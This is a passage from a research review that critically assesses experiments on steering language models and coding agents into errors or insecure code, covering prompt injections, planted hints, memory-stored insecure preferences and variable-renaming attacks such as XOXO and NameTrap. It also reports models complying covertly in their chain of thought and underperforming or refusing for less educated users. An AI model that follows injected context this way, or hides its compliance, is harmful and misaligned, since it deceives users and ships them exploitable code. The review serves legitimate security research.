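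| Judging other models' answers (JudgeLM) | 85.0 | 79.9–83.4 | 70.5 | below 1 to 1.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.9 percent on the general-knowledge test when given ordinary prompt injections, which contained no puzzle. This is within the range for the distracting tasks, so the puzzles added little to the effect of an instruction on this test. The kind of puzzle mattered more on mathematics. Logic puzzles lowered Claude's accuracy to 69.2 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for ordinary injections and 95.7 percent for competition mathematics problems.

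Greater size didn't protect a model either. On the general-knowledge test, the Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters did better than the 4-billion version without an attack, but worse under attack. An attacker who succeeds against one model therefore can't assume that the same text will work on a larger or newer one, and may not know which model the victim uses.

Some models also followed the inserted instruction in their chain of thought without mentioning it in the answer, which Zhang and colleagues call covert compliance. A user who reads only the final answer would see a mistake with no visible cause, though someone who inspected the input could find the instruction.

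### The value of a wrong answer to an attacker

Among irrelevant texts that contain no instruction, lookalike passages come closest to a reliable attack. On the document test, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33 percent, so at least 61 percent of its correct answers became wrong. An attacker could expect a similar result on similar questions if the victim used that model and the passage reached it. Random documents lowered the same model's score on that test by only 3 points, and the most effective CatAttack sentence changed only a few of R1's answers. It is well established that irrelevant text causes errors in some older models, but how reliably it does so depends heavily on the text, the task and the model.

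A bigger obstacle is that attackers have little control over which error irrelevant text causes. For example, an attacker might want a company's assistant to approve a loan that the company should refuse. An irrelevant sentence might make the assistant miscalculate the applicant's income, but the error could as easily lower the figure as raise it. Someone who only wants a competitor's system to perform badly could use errors in either direction, but most other attackers need a particular error.

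Added text can sometimes steer a model to a chosen answer. In one transcript reproduced by Rajeev and colleagues, R1 reaches contradictions in a geometry problem and then gives the number suggested by the added sentence. In the judging test, Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model prefer a particular response, which could directly benefit whoever wrote it. But the geometry example relies on a hint and the judging test on an explicit instruction. Both inputs therefore contain information about the answer the attacker wants, and a person reading them can see it too.

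Deniability varies with the kind of text. An irrelevant document among hundreds of search results would attract less attention than a stray sentence at the end of a mathematics problem, even if the sentence looks harmless. Rajeev and colleagues state that people ignore such sentences when solving the problem, but the experiment tested only models, and a person checking the text for tampering may not ignore them.

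An attacker can waste a victim's money and time without making the model's answer wrong, because longer outputs cost more and take longer to generate. Rajeev and colleagues cite an earlier attack, OverThink, in which decoy problems in retrieved documents made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens, though the answer may still be correct.

In software, a functional test would catch many of the errors these benchmarks count. The code in the web-page example lacks a security check but would still pass such a test, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would mark it as correct.

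## Experiments with details about the user or the setting

A coding assistant often receives facts about the people it works for. A company may describe its business in the system prompt, and a memory feature may carry a user's nationality or job from one conversation to the next. These facts seldom change what correct code looks like, and a reviewer would find them ordinary. Several experiments have tested whether models write worse code or give worse answers after reading them.

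### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The best-known experiment is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company, which sells security products, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography, and paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed only in what they said about the customer. Some described a bank, a laboratory or a well-known American company. Others placed the customer in Tibet or Taiwan, or said it was run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each model ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 responses.

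When the prompt gave no details about the customer, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for a Tibet-based industrial control system (computers that run machinery, for example in factories), the share was 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent.

A language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human rater checked 85 randomly chosen responses and agreed with the model on whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of cases. Scoring errors could create a gap between wordings only if they affected some wordings more than others. This could happen if the model was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet, for example in a comment or a page title, and CrowdStrike gives no separate accuracy figure for such code.

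One of CrowdStrike's examples comes close to what an attacker would want. The company asked R1 for a complete web application, using a prompt about Uyghurs that combined several sensitive subjects. The application worked, but R1 had left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. When the request was repeated, every application had severe vulnerabilities, and 35 percent stored passwords with weak protection or none. Applications for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many applications it generated, so this comparison only illustrates an effect.

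R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, even after planning the code in detail in its chain of thought. A refusal doesn't help an attacker who wants a hidden flaw, because the user sees the refusal immediately.

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to explain the differences. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. One possibility it suggests is emergent misalignment, in which training to follow Chinese political rules may have taught the model to associate certain names with something negative. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions the simpler possibility that the training data contains fewer good programming sources from regions such as Tibet. Testing two Western models with the sensitive wordings would help to separate these explanations,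 but CrowdStrike published only baselines for those models.

### How far the figures go

The Tibet result rests on few responses. Fifty tasks and five runs make 250, and 27.2 percent of 250 is exactly 68. Suppose that the baseline also comes from 250 responses and that all responses are independent. The usual test for two proportions then gives

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

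where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

That would be reasonable evidence if Tibet had been the only wording, but there were 120 to compare with the baseline. If none of them had an effect, we would still expect three or four to show a gap this large, about half of them increases. The strictest common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. To pass it with 250 responses, the rate for the Tibet wording would have had to be about 33 percent. Measuring the baseline on many more responses would raise z to at most 3.3, below the 3.5 that the correction requires.

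The sample was also small for an effect of this size. An experiment needs about 414 responses in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. With 250 in each group, the chance is 59 percent.

The results are only approximately independent, because each task appears five times in each group. Both groups contain the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the test may be too conservative for these 50 tasks. But the wording may affect some tasks more than others, and 50 tasks is a small sample for a conclusion about coding in general.

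None of this refutes the broader finding. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. It does not name its tests, and it may have pooled several wordings. The published list contains 12 general settings and 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, plus 13 named organisations. Since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, each place or group probably appeared in 12 wordings, or 3,000 responses. With that many responses in each group, a rise from 19 to 22 percent would give a z of 2.9. An 8-point rise across all 12 wordings would be very strong evidence, but the company gives no pooled rates.

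The size of the rise also depends on the baseline. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported earlier figures from the same company. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8 percent of DeepSeek's code for an industrial control system had flaws when the request named no sensitive group. If this figure comes from the same data and scoring, which is uncertain, nearly half of the 8.2-point rise came from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. The remaining gap of 4.4 points would give a z of 1.1 (p ≈ 0.26).

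The largest gap in those earlier figures was for the Islamic State, at 42.1 percent. DeepSeek refused 61 percent of these requests, so one wording would leave about 98 responses. Even so, the difference from 22.8 percent would give a z of 3.6, just enough to remain significant after the correction. But a request on behalf of a terrorist group does not seem benign, and the requests DeepSeek answered may not be typical of the rest.

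### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes four attempts to find the effect. gersonkroiz and Aditya Singh, working in a research training programme called MATS, compared two of the most prominent sensitive subjects with a control.

The pair began by running 20 tasks five times each, for 100 responses per group, and had a language model score the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about the weakness each task was likely to produce. Neither method showed a noticeable difference. On general programming problems, R1 worked normally even when the prompt was openly hostile to Chinese interests, and it began to refuse only when the prompt called the customer a terrorist group. Finally, they used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a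 test that Meta and CrowdStrike developed. It uses a static analyser, a program that looks for weaknesses in code without running it. They again saw no noticeable difference.

gersonkroiz warns that the failure may lie in the approach, because the original post omits many details of the design and neither researcher has a background in security. Readers also noticed that about 85 percent of R1's responses counted as vulnerable even in the control group. One reader with experience in web security suspected a faulty scorer, looked through the responses, and concluded that the code really was that insecure.

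A baseline of 85 percent leaves little room for an increase. In the original experiment, the Tibet wording multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6. The same change in odds would raise an 85 percent rate to only about 90 percent, and detecting that difference would take nearly 700 responses per group. The table gives the chance that each comparison would produce a significant result (p below 0.05) if the effect were real, again assuming independent responses.

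| Comparison | Responses per group | Rates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, one wording | 250 | 19% and 27.2% | 59% |
| gersonkroiz, own tasks | 100 | 85% and 90% | 19% |
| gersonkroiz, own tasks, if the baseline had been lower | 100 | 19% and 27.2% | 28% |
| gersonkroiz, CyberSecEval 4, if its baseline was similar to CrowdStrike's | 282 | 19% and 27.2% | 64% |

The test with the static analyser is therefore the most informative of the four, but it could easily have missed an effect of this size. The failed attempts still make a large, general effect less likely. If sensitive subjects had doubled the rate of vulnerable code from 19 to 38 percent, 282 responses per group would almost certainly have revealed it.

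The two baselines, 19 and 85 percent, are for the same model, but the tasks differed and the scoring standard may have too. In the replication, any score of 3 or more counted as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike doesn't publish its cut-off. Changing the tasks, and perhaps the scoring, moved the measured rate by 66 points, eight times the effect the experiments were meant to detect.

### Nationality, gender and experience

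An assistant's memory is more likely to contain ordinary personal details than a reference to a politically sensitive customer. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 invented users, or personas, covering every combination of three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. Each prompt described the developer whom the model was helping and then gave one of 1,055 programming problems. The researchers had tried five ways of presenting these details and chose the one that most reliably led the model to mention them, so the experiment probably shows more influence than a passing mention would.

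The two models, both from 2025, produced more than 35,000 usable programs between them.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with no persona | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Problems solved, average over 18 personas | 66.0% | 41.2% |
| Change for individual personas, in points | −3.6 to −0.2 | +3.4 to +5.7 |
| Personas with a significant change after correction | 1 | 18 |
| Security warnings from a static analyser | 40 in about 20,000 programs | 916 in 16,117 programs |

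Gemini did slightly worse with every persona, by 1.54 points on average, while gpt-oss-120b did better with every persona. Gemini's only significant drop was with the persona of a junior, non-binary Indian developer. With that persona, it failed 78 problems that it had solved without a persona, and solved 40 that it had failed without one.

All 18 personas scored below the baseline, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every comparison uses the same single run without a persona. If that run scored high by chance, every persona would look worse. Even the persona closest to the baseline differed from it on about 112 problems, which suggests that chance alone moves a single run's score by about 0.7 points. The average drop is about twice that, so it may be real, but it isn't far beyond what chance could produce.

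A likelier explanation for the improvement in gpt-oss-120b is that the personas mainly changed how often the model reached its output limit. It reached the limit before it had finished reasoning on 275 problems without a persona and on 177 to 228 with one. The researchers had to exclude these responses from the analysis of code quality, but the reported accuracies match a total of 1,055 problems, so unfinished responses seem to count as failures. Among finished responses, the model solved about 49.6 percent without a persona and 51.0 percent with one, which shrinks the gain from 4.5 percentage points to about 1.4. This comparison isn't clean, since the unfinished problems were mostly hard ones.

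The models clearly processed the personal details. Gemini used a greeting from the user's culture in about 65 percent of its responses, and gpt-oss-120b mentioned nationality in 70 percent of its chains of thought but only 17 percent of its final responses. Gemini's code also scored lower on a maintainability index, especially for junior developers, although comments in Portuguese or Spanish may have affected the scores. gpt-oss-120b's scores did not change significantly.

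Gupta and colleagues found no systematic link between personas and security warnings. All of Gemini's 40 warnings were of low severity. This is weak evidence that personas don't affect security, because the problems come from programming competitions. Solutions to such problems seldom handle passwords or build web pages, so there are few security checks for a model to omit.

### Lower answer quality for some users

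Outside programming, personal details have had larger effects, at least on older models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about common misconceptions and the rest from science exams. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, a small Meta model.

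On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for users who were not native speakers of English. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, GPT-4 was only slightly less accurate for less educated users, and the differences were not significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent when given no biography. The researchers also found many of its refusals to less educated users condescending. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users less than 2 percent of the time.

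A model that answers a question correctly for one user but refuses to answer it for another has the knowledge. In that respect the result resembles sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that earlier researchers used that word for models that endorsed misconceptions or gave wrong information when the user seemed less educated. They suggest two causes: prejudice in the training data, and human raters who reward answers that match their own beliefs.

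The effect depended on the model and could reverse. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but better than its baseline for Chinese users and American men. GPT-4 and Llama performed essentially the same across countries for these users. Language models had written most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. A biography full of clichés is also less likely than a plain job title to pass as ordinary context.

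### Unclear requests

Changes to the request itself have produced the largest effects on security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 165 Python tasks. Experts wrote four versions of each task, ranging from a precise specification to one with missing details and contradictions. No version mentioned security. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable programs among those that did what the request asked, averaged over the models.

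| Type of weakness | Precise | Mostly clear | Vague | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Handling of errors and exceptional cases | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Unsafe handling of input | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Calculation | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Vague requests more than tripled access-control flaws but had little effect on calculation errors. Unsafe handling of input, which includes the cross-site scripting in the web-page example, didn't become more common overall. The researchers suggest that the obvious way to write code that handles input is insecure however clear the request is, whereas access control requires the model to work out who should be allowed to do what.

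They also reworded every request without changing its meaning, by replacing words or rearranging the information. For any given type of weakness and level of clarity, the rates for the different wordings stayed within 5.6 points of one another. Missing or contradictory information therefore made the results worse, rather than the choice of words. As with the averages in the coding experiments on irrelevant text, these rates don't rule out that rewording breaks some tasks and repairs others.

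Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, tested smaller changes. They removed one phrase at a time from 150 coding requests, which gave 4,320 shortened requests for each of three programming languages. Three open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B) wrote the code, and a static analyser checked it.

Most removals made little difference. In Python, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 40.7 to 45.5 percent for Qwen, from 38.0 to 45.2 percent for Phi-4 and from 37.3 to 39.1 percent for Athene. The paper's text calls these changes decreases, but its counts show increases. With only 150 original requests, none of the three differences is statistically significant by a simple test. In C, the analyser flagged at most two of the original programs for each model, too few to compare.

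When the removed phrase came from a late sentence in a Python request, the vulnerability rate was up to 2.2 times as high as for other removals, and in a few groups it reached 100 percent. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that late sentences contain conditions that keep the code safe. But they compared removals at one position with all other removals, not each shortened request with its own original. Only long requests have a sixth sentence, and they may describe programs that are harder to secure even when nothing is removed. Comparing each shortened request with its original would be needed to separate the two explanations.

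Removing phrases about how or under what conditions something should happen also raised the rate in Python by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. This agrees with the results on vague requests, because such phrases can contain the requirement that makes the code safe. The result is less relevant to the claim about innocuous additions, because the model lost information it needed.

### What an attacker could count on

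If the Tibet result is exactly right, about 27 of every 100 responses would be vulnerable, but 19 of those would have been vulnerable without the added detail. The detail therefore accounts for about eight, fewer than half as many as occur without it. That increase might still be useful to an attacker with many possible targets, but someone with a single chance could not rely on the detail to produce a flaw.

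The attacker couldn't choose the flaw either. The experiments report how often code was vulnerable, and none shows that a particular detail reliably produces a particular weakness. Knowing how one model reacts also doesn't help much in predicting how another will. The same personas were associated with lower accuracy in Gemini and higher accuracy in gpt-oss-120b, and foreign biographies that made Claude refuse more often had almost no effect on refusals by GPT-4. The DeepSeek-R1 results are for a model from January 2025, and a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without telling outsiders.

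Vague requests are more dependable, with increases of about 35 points for two types of weakness, averaged over ten models. But the user normally writes the request, although a coding agent may take its task from a specification or bug report that other people can edit. Even then, the largest effects required contradictions that a careful reader could notice. Vague requests also produced more code that didn't work as intended, which gives the developer a reason to check it again.

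By contrast, details about the customer are easy to overlook when they are true, but the victim usually supplies them. An outsider would have to gain control of the system prompt or the stored profile to insert a false description, and the victim might well notice it, for example if it placed an Ohio company in Tibet. Without that access, an attacker who trusted the CrowdStrike result could use it only to choose victims whose own prompts already contain the sensitive detail.

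## Experiments in which an attacker edits what a coding assistant reads

A contributor to a software project can edit files that a colleague's coding assistant will read, and can test each edit privately first. Researchers have tried edits that contain explicit instructions, edits that contain hints, and edits that just rename existing functions and variables. Only the renaming clearly counts as benign-seeming context, but the other experiments help show how much of the effect remains as the instructions become less explicit.

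### Instructions and hints

In *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) tested an attack that inserts explicit malicious instructions of fewer than 500 characters into a programming prompt. They told seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, to add one of three general flaws, such as a memory leak, to 164 small programs. Five models added each flaw more than 95 percent of the time, and the models that programmed best also followed the malicious instructions best. In 16 further scenarios, each about one known weakness, every model produced the weakness in at least 75 percent of the scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. Each model answered each of these scenarios only once, and the researchers did not check whether the resulting programs worked.

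None of this required a jailbreak. Heibel and Lowd point out that resetting a random seed or extending a list is a normal request in many programs. The experiment shows roughly how far a model will comply when the attacker can ask directly, but anyone who read the prompt would find the request.

*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) compared instructions with weaker influences. The study ran 2,800 trials covering five types of weakness on four models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of programs with the intended weakness.

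| Added to the prompt | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Subtle cue | 20 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Insecure example | 20 | 20.4 | 75 | 10 | 31.4 |
| Explicit instruction | 20 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 55.0 |

On average, subtle cues worked about a third as often as instructions. With GPT-4, cues worked 10 percent of the time and instructions 80 percent. With CodeLlama, the cues seem to have removed the flaws that occurred without them. Some of the cues resembled instructions, because they suggested that the programmer could skip a check. Text with no such suggestion would presumably have less effect.

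The paper's figures are inconsistent, so even this comparison is rough. Each technique had the same number of trials, so GPT-4's overall rate under attack should be the average of its three rates, 33.3 percent. A second table gives 40.0 percent, and the rates by type of weakness in a third table average 26.4 percent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding figures are 71.7, 68.7 and 49.6 percent. GPT-4 had 75 trials per technique, and no whole number of programs out of 75 rounds to 10 percent.

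The trials also used prompts of at most 512 tokens. Attacks succeeded 62.1 percent of the time when the manipulated text came just before the function to be written, compared with 22.7 percent when it was at least 300 tokens away. A coding agent may read many thousands of tokens, so a planted line will often be much further from the code it is meant to influence.

The middling result for insecure examples fits the imitation experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, who also cite earlier work in which models reproduced defects from commented-out code.

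### Preferences stored in memory

An instruction is harder to notice if the assistant received it weeks ago. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Qwen (3.5 Plus) and Grok (4.2), which can all remember facts about a user between conversations. For each of 194 programming tasks, the researchers had the product remember that the user preferred a particular insecure method because it made debugging easier. They then requested the program three times in new sessions.

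The share of vulnerable programs rose in every product and programming language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. It rose from 54.3 to 69.0 percent for ChatGPT in Python and from 49.3 to 91.3 percent for Grok in JavaScript. Adding 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory did not weaken the effect.

The paper describes a careless user rather than an attacker, and the stored preference names the insecure method outright. That makes it an instruction, so the result doesn't show what innocuous context can do. The result is still relevant to deniability, because users got less help tracing the flaw to its cause when the preference came from memory. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3 percent of its responses and Gemini in 10.3 percent. When the researchers put the same sentence in the request, both products mentioned it more than half the time. ChatGPT also attached a security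 warning to 67.4 percent of its vulnerable programs when the preference was in the request, but to only 27.6 percent when it came from memory.

An outsider would still need a way to write to the memory. Chen and colleagues state that ChatGPT can save a preference it finds in a code comment, but in their experiment the user supplied every preference. Project instruction files are an easier target because anyone who can edit the project can edit them. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines files that present the removal of defensive checks as an engineering convention. A coding agent loads such a file at the start of each session and treats it as instructions, so this too is a borderline case.

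### Renaming without changing the program

In the XOXO attack by Štorek and colleagues, the attacker is a contributor who can commit changes to a shared project. The attacker works out which parts of the project a colleague's assistant is likely to read, then renames functions or variables there, adding no instructions or hints and leaving the program's behavior unchanged.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. The victim was adding a search page to a web application, and the attacker had renamed one variable in the same file. Copilot wrote a database query that included the visitor's search text unchecked, so a visitor could run database commands by typing them as a search, a weakness called SQL injection. Copilot had written the query safely when the variable had its old name. The result was consistent across several sessions and also occurred when the variable was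 in a different file that the first one imported. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub and believe the company has since fixed this case.

The demonstration shows that renaming a variable can defeat a commercial assistant that has protections against insecure suggestions. But it is a single case, and the variable's name already referred to database queries, so the edit had some connection to the victim's task.

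The main experiment tested eight models without a commercial assistant. Each prompt contained a Python task and three functions chosen at random from the same collection. It asked the model to follow the style of those functions and to reuse them if possible, which probably gave them more influence than in an ordinary request. For each task that a model had solved, an automated search tried different names in the three functions to find ones that would make the model fail.

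On average, the search caused a bug in 83.67 percent of these tasks and a working but vulnerable program in 52.26 percent. Causing a bug took at most about 500 queries on average, while causing a vulnerability took thousands. The vulnerability results in the table come from the search guided by the model's confidence, except for Claude, where the researchers could only run an unguided search.

| Model | Tasks solved securely, out of 25 | Share of those the search broke | Average queries per task |
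|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 10 | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 12 | 62.6% | 2,927 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 9 | 66.7% | 2,984 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 12 | 64.0% | 3,239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 54.0% | 3,719 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 12 | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 13 | 27.7% | 5,839 |

The samples are very small. Claude's 40 percent is four tasks out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 percent. Every task is a single Python function.

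The resulting flaws are useful to an attacker. In one task, GPT-4.1 wrote a function to check whether a link stays within a given website. Before the renaming, the function accepted example.com and its subdomains. Afterwards, it accepted any address that ended in those letters, so an attacker could register a longer name with the same ending. In another task, the model left out a check for line breaks in text that goes into the header of a web response, which could let an attacker add headers. The attack produced 17 types of weakness across the eight models. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the vulnerable program looked reasonable but lacked a check that the original had included. For about half the tasks in one collection, at least one model wrote a program with a bug subtle enough that the program still passed more than 90 percent of the tests.

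The experiment gives good evidence that renaming affects individual prompts. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so an unchanged prompt should give the same answer each time (though Anthropic doesn't fully guarantee this for Claude), and any new failure can be attributed to the new names. The experiment doesn't show that renaming lowers average quality, because the search only attacked tasks that the model had solved. For the six open-weight models, trying names without guidance broke nearly as many tasks as the guided search did, and slightly more for DeepSeek Coder 33B. This suggests that the models handle equivalent code inconsistently (the fragility explanation) and that the new names didn't have to mean anything to cause failures.

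Štorek and colleagues also report that the attack becomes easier at a higher temperature. At 1.0, the vulnerability rate for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rose from 27.7 to 82.5 percent. But at that temperature the model gives varying answers to an unchanged prompt, and the search averaged 1,456 queries per task, so some of the failures would have occurred without any renaming. The experiment has no control that shows how many.

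### Names chosen to suggest a flaw

In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose meaningful names that would make an insecure method look normal for the project. They aimed at one of four weaknesses: running operating-system commands built from unchecked input, cross-site scripting, outdated cryptography, and loading saved data in a way that can execute code hidden in it.

The attacker publishes a renamed Python file, and a developer later asks a coding agent to complete it. To build the files, the researchers took code from 31 popular GitHub projects and deleted lines that two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, had flagged as insecure, leaving a gap for the agent to fill. They kept a renamed file as bait only if an agent had produced the intended weakness in a trial. Agents then completed each bait file in new sessions, and an attempt succeeded if either scanner reported the weakness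 at medium severity or higher.

The table gives success rates for six agents, all running a compressed version of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the two control conditions, the new names were random or deliberately neutral.

| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
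| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |
| Average | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

The suggestive names worked better than both controls with every agent. This result is the strongest evidence so far that the meaning of a name can steer an agent towards a chosen weakness, and it fits the theory that models infer a project's conventions from its code.

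This experiment also used few files. For OpenCode, the percentages match ten attempts on each of 13 files, only one of which concerned cryptography. The 100 percent success rate for operating-system commands in Aider appears to come from two files. Some of the totals for random names also look slightly too high. Weighting Aider's rates for the four weaknesses as in the NameTrap row gives random names a success rate of 12 percent rather than 20.

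### The clean baseline

Chang and colleagues report a rate of 0 percent for the original files because of how they selected the files. Before any renaming, each agent completed each file ten times, and the researchers discarded the file if any attempt produced the target weakness. The 0 percent rate therefore doesn't show that the attack caused every flaw.

Ten clean runs are weak evidence that a file is safe. If the true rate of flawed runs is p, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)^10. This is about 5 percent for p = 0.26, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A file with a true rate of 10 percent would pass the screening 35 percent of the time, and later runs would show flaws even if nobody touched it. The screening also required the agent to edit the file in only one of the ten runs, so a file could pass because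 the agent had written almost nothing in it.

The controls with neutral and random names are a fairer comparison, because they include flaws that would have occurred anyway. The suggestive names added 24.5 and 19.3 percentage points over these controls. These differences may still overstate the effect of suggestive names, because each NameTrap file had already produced the weakness in a trial, after up to ten rounds of renaming, and the paper describes no such selection for the controls. Random names that had passed the same trial would probably also produce the weakness more often than average.

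The success measure is also limited because a scanner alert doesn't prove that code is exploitable. For example, old hash functions are unsafe for passwords but acceptable for spotting duplicate files, and a scanner may not be able to distinguish the two uses. The tasks make such alerts likely, because each gap is a place where the project's own programmers had written code that a scanner flagged.

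Chang and colleagues also did not report whether the completed programs worked. Research on a related attack, in which misleading bug reports cause an agent to write a vulnerable repair, uses a stricter standard. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the repair passes its functional tests and contains the intended flaw. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) also requires the repaired program to pass the project's tests.

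### Other models and agents

In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues ran ten models in three of the agents. The average success rate was 22.3 percent. The table lists five of the models.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30.8% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% |
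| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The same model could be highly susceptible in one agent and much less susceptible in another, although the small number of files again makes the extremes uncertain. Gemma's 75 percent seems to come from four files and Claude Haiku's 40 percent from one. All ten models are small, mid-sized, or cheaper versions of larger ones, so the experiment doesn't show how a flagship model would respond.

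These tests used the same agent and model to produce the bait and to complete it. That favours the attacker, who in the paper's threat model doesn't know which agent or model the victim uses. Even so, bait that had just worked in a trial failed in more than three out of four later attempts.

The researchers started with 200 files for each of the thirty combinations of agent and model, and ended up with 296 bait files in total, or about ten per combination. Some files failed the initial screening, and others never yielded a working set of names. The success rates cover only the files that remained, so they are right for an attacker who can publish whichever files work best, but too high for one who needs to target a particular file.

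The success rate also depended on the type of weakness. It averaged 28.2 percent for unsafe loading of data and 26.8 percent for outdated cryptography, but 18.8 percent for operating-system commands and 11.9 percent for cross-site scripting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the first two are easier to induce because the insecure version is a single common library call. To produce cross-site scripting, a model has to leave out a conversion that it usually includes in web code.

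When the researchers wrote the request in Traditional Chinese, the average rose from 22.3 to 27.7 percent. They report no rate for Chinese requests with the original files, so the models may simply write less secure code when asked in Chinese.

The tests of transfer, in which one model makes the bait and another completes the file, have the same gap. The bait produced the weakness at least once in 65.5 percent of the pairs of models for operating-system commands, and in 71.5 to 86.3 percent for the other three weaknesses. "At least once" is a low threshold, because a model that makes the mistake 5 percent of the time without an attack would have a 40 percent chance of making it at least once in ten attempts.

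Individual results varied widely. One set of files succeeded 20 percent of the time with the model that had made it and 100 percent with another, while many combinations of files and model had no successes. High rates may not reflect the attack, because each file had passed the screening only with the model that made the bait. In Codex, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced cross-site scripting in 60 to 100 percent of its attempts, whichever model had chosen the names. Yet DeepSeek itself had produced no usable bait of this type in that agent, probably because it makes this mistake so often on the original files that few or none passed its own screening. If so, its high rates mostly reflect mistakes it would have made without the attack.

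### Why the two renaming attacks score so differently

Chang and colleagues also ran XOXO on their four weaknesses and reported a success rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 52.26 percent in the original paper. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right.

The original figure is the share of tasks that a long search eventually broke, while the comparison in *NameTrap* stopped XOXO after 200 queries. By a rough calculation, the shorter search alone could account for most of the gap. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the long search broke four of ten tasks and averaged 4,690 queries per task. That is about 11,700 queries per success, assuming that the average includes the failed searches. For GPT-4.1 it is about 8,300. If successes were spread evenly over the queries, a limit of 200 would give success rates of about 1.7 percent for Claude and 2.4 percent for GPT-4.1. The close match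 with 2.1 percent is partly luck, since the models and tasks differ and the most fragile tasks probably break early.

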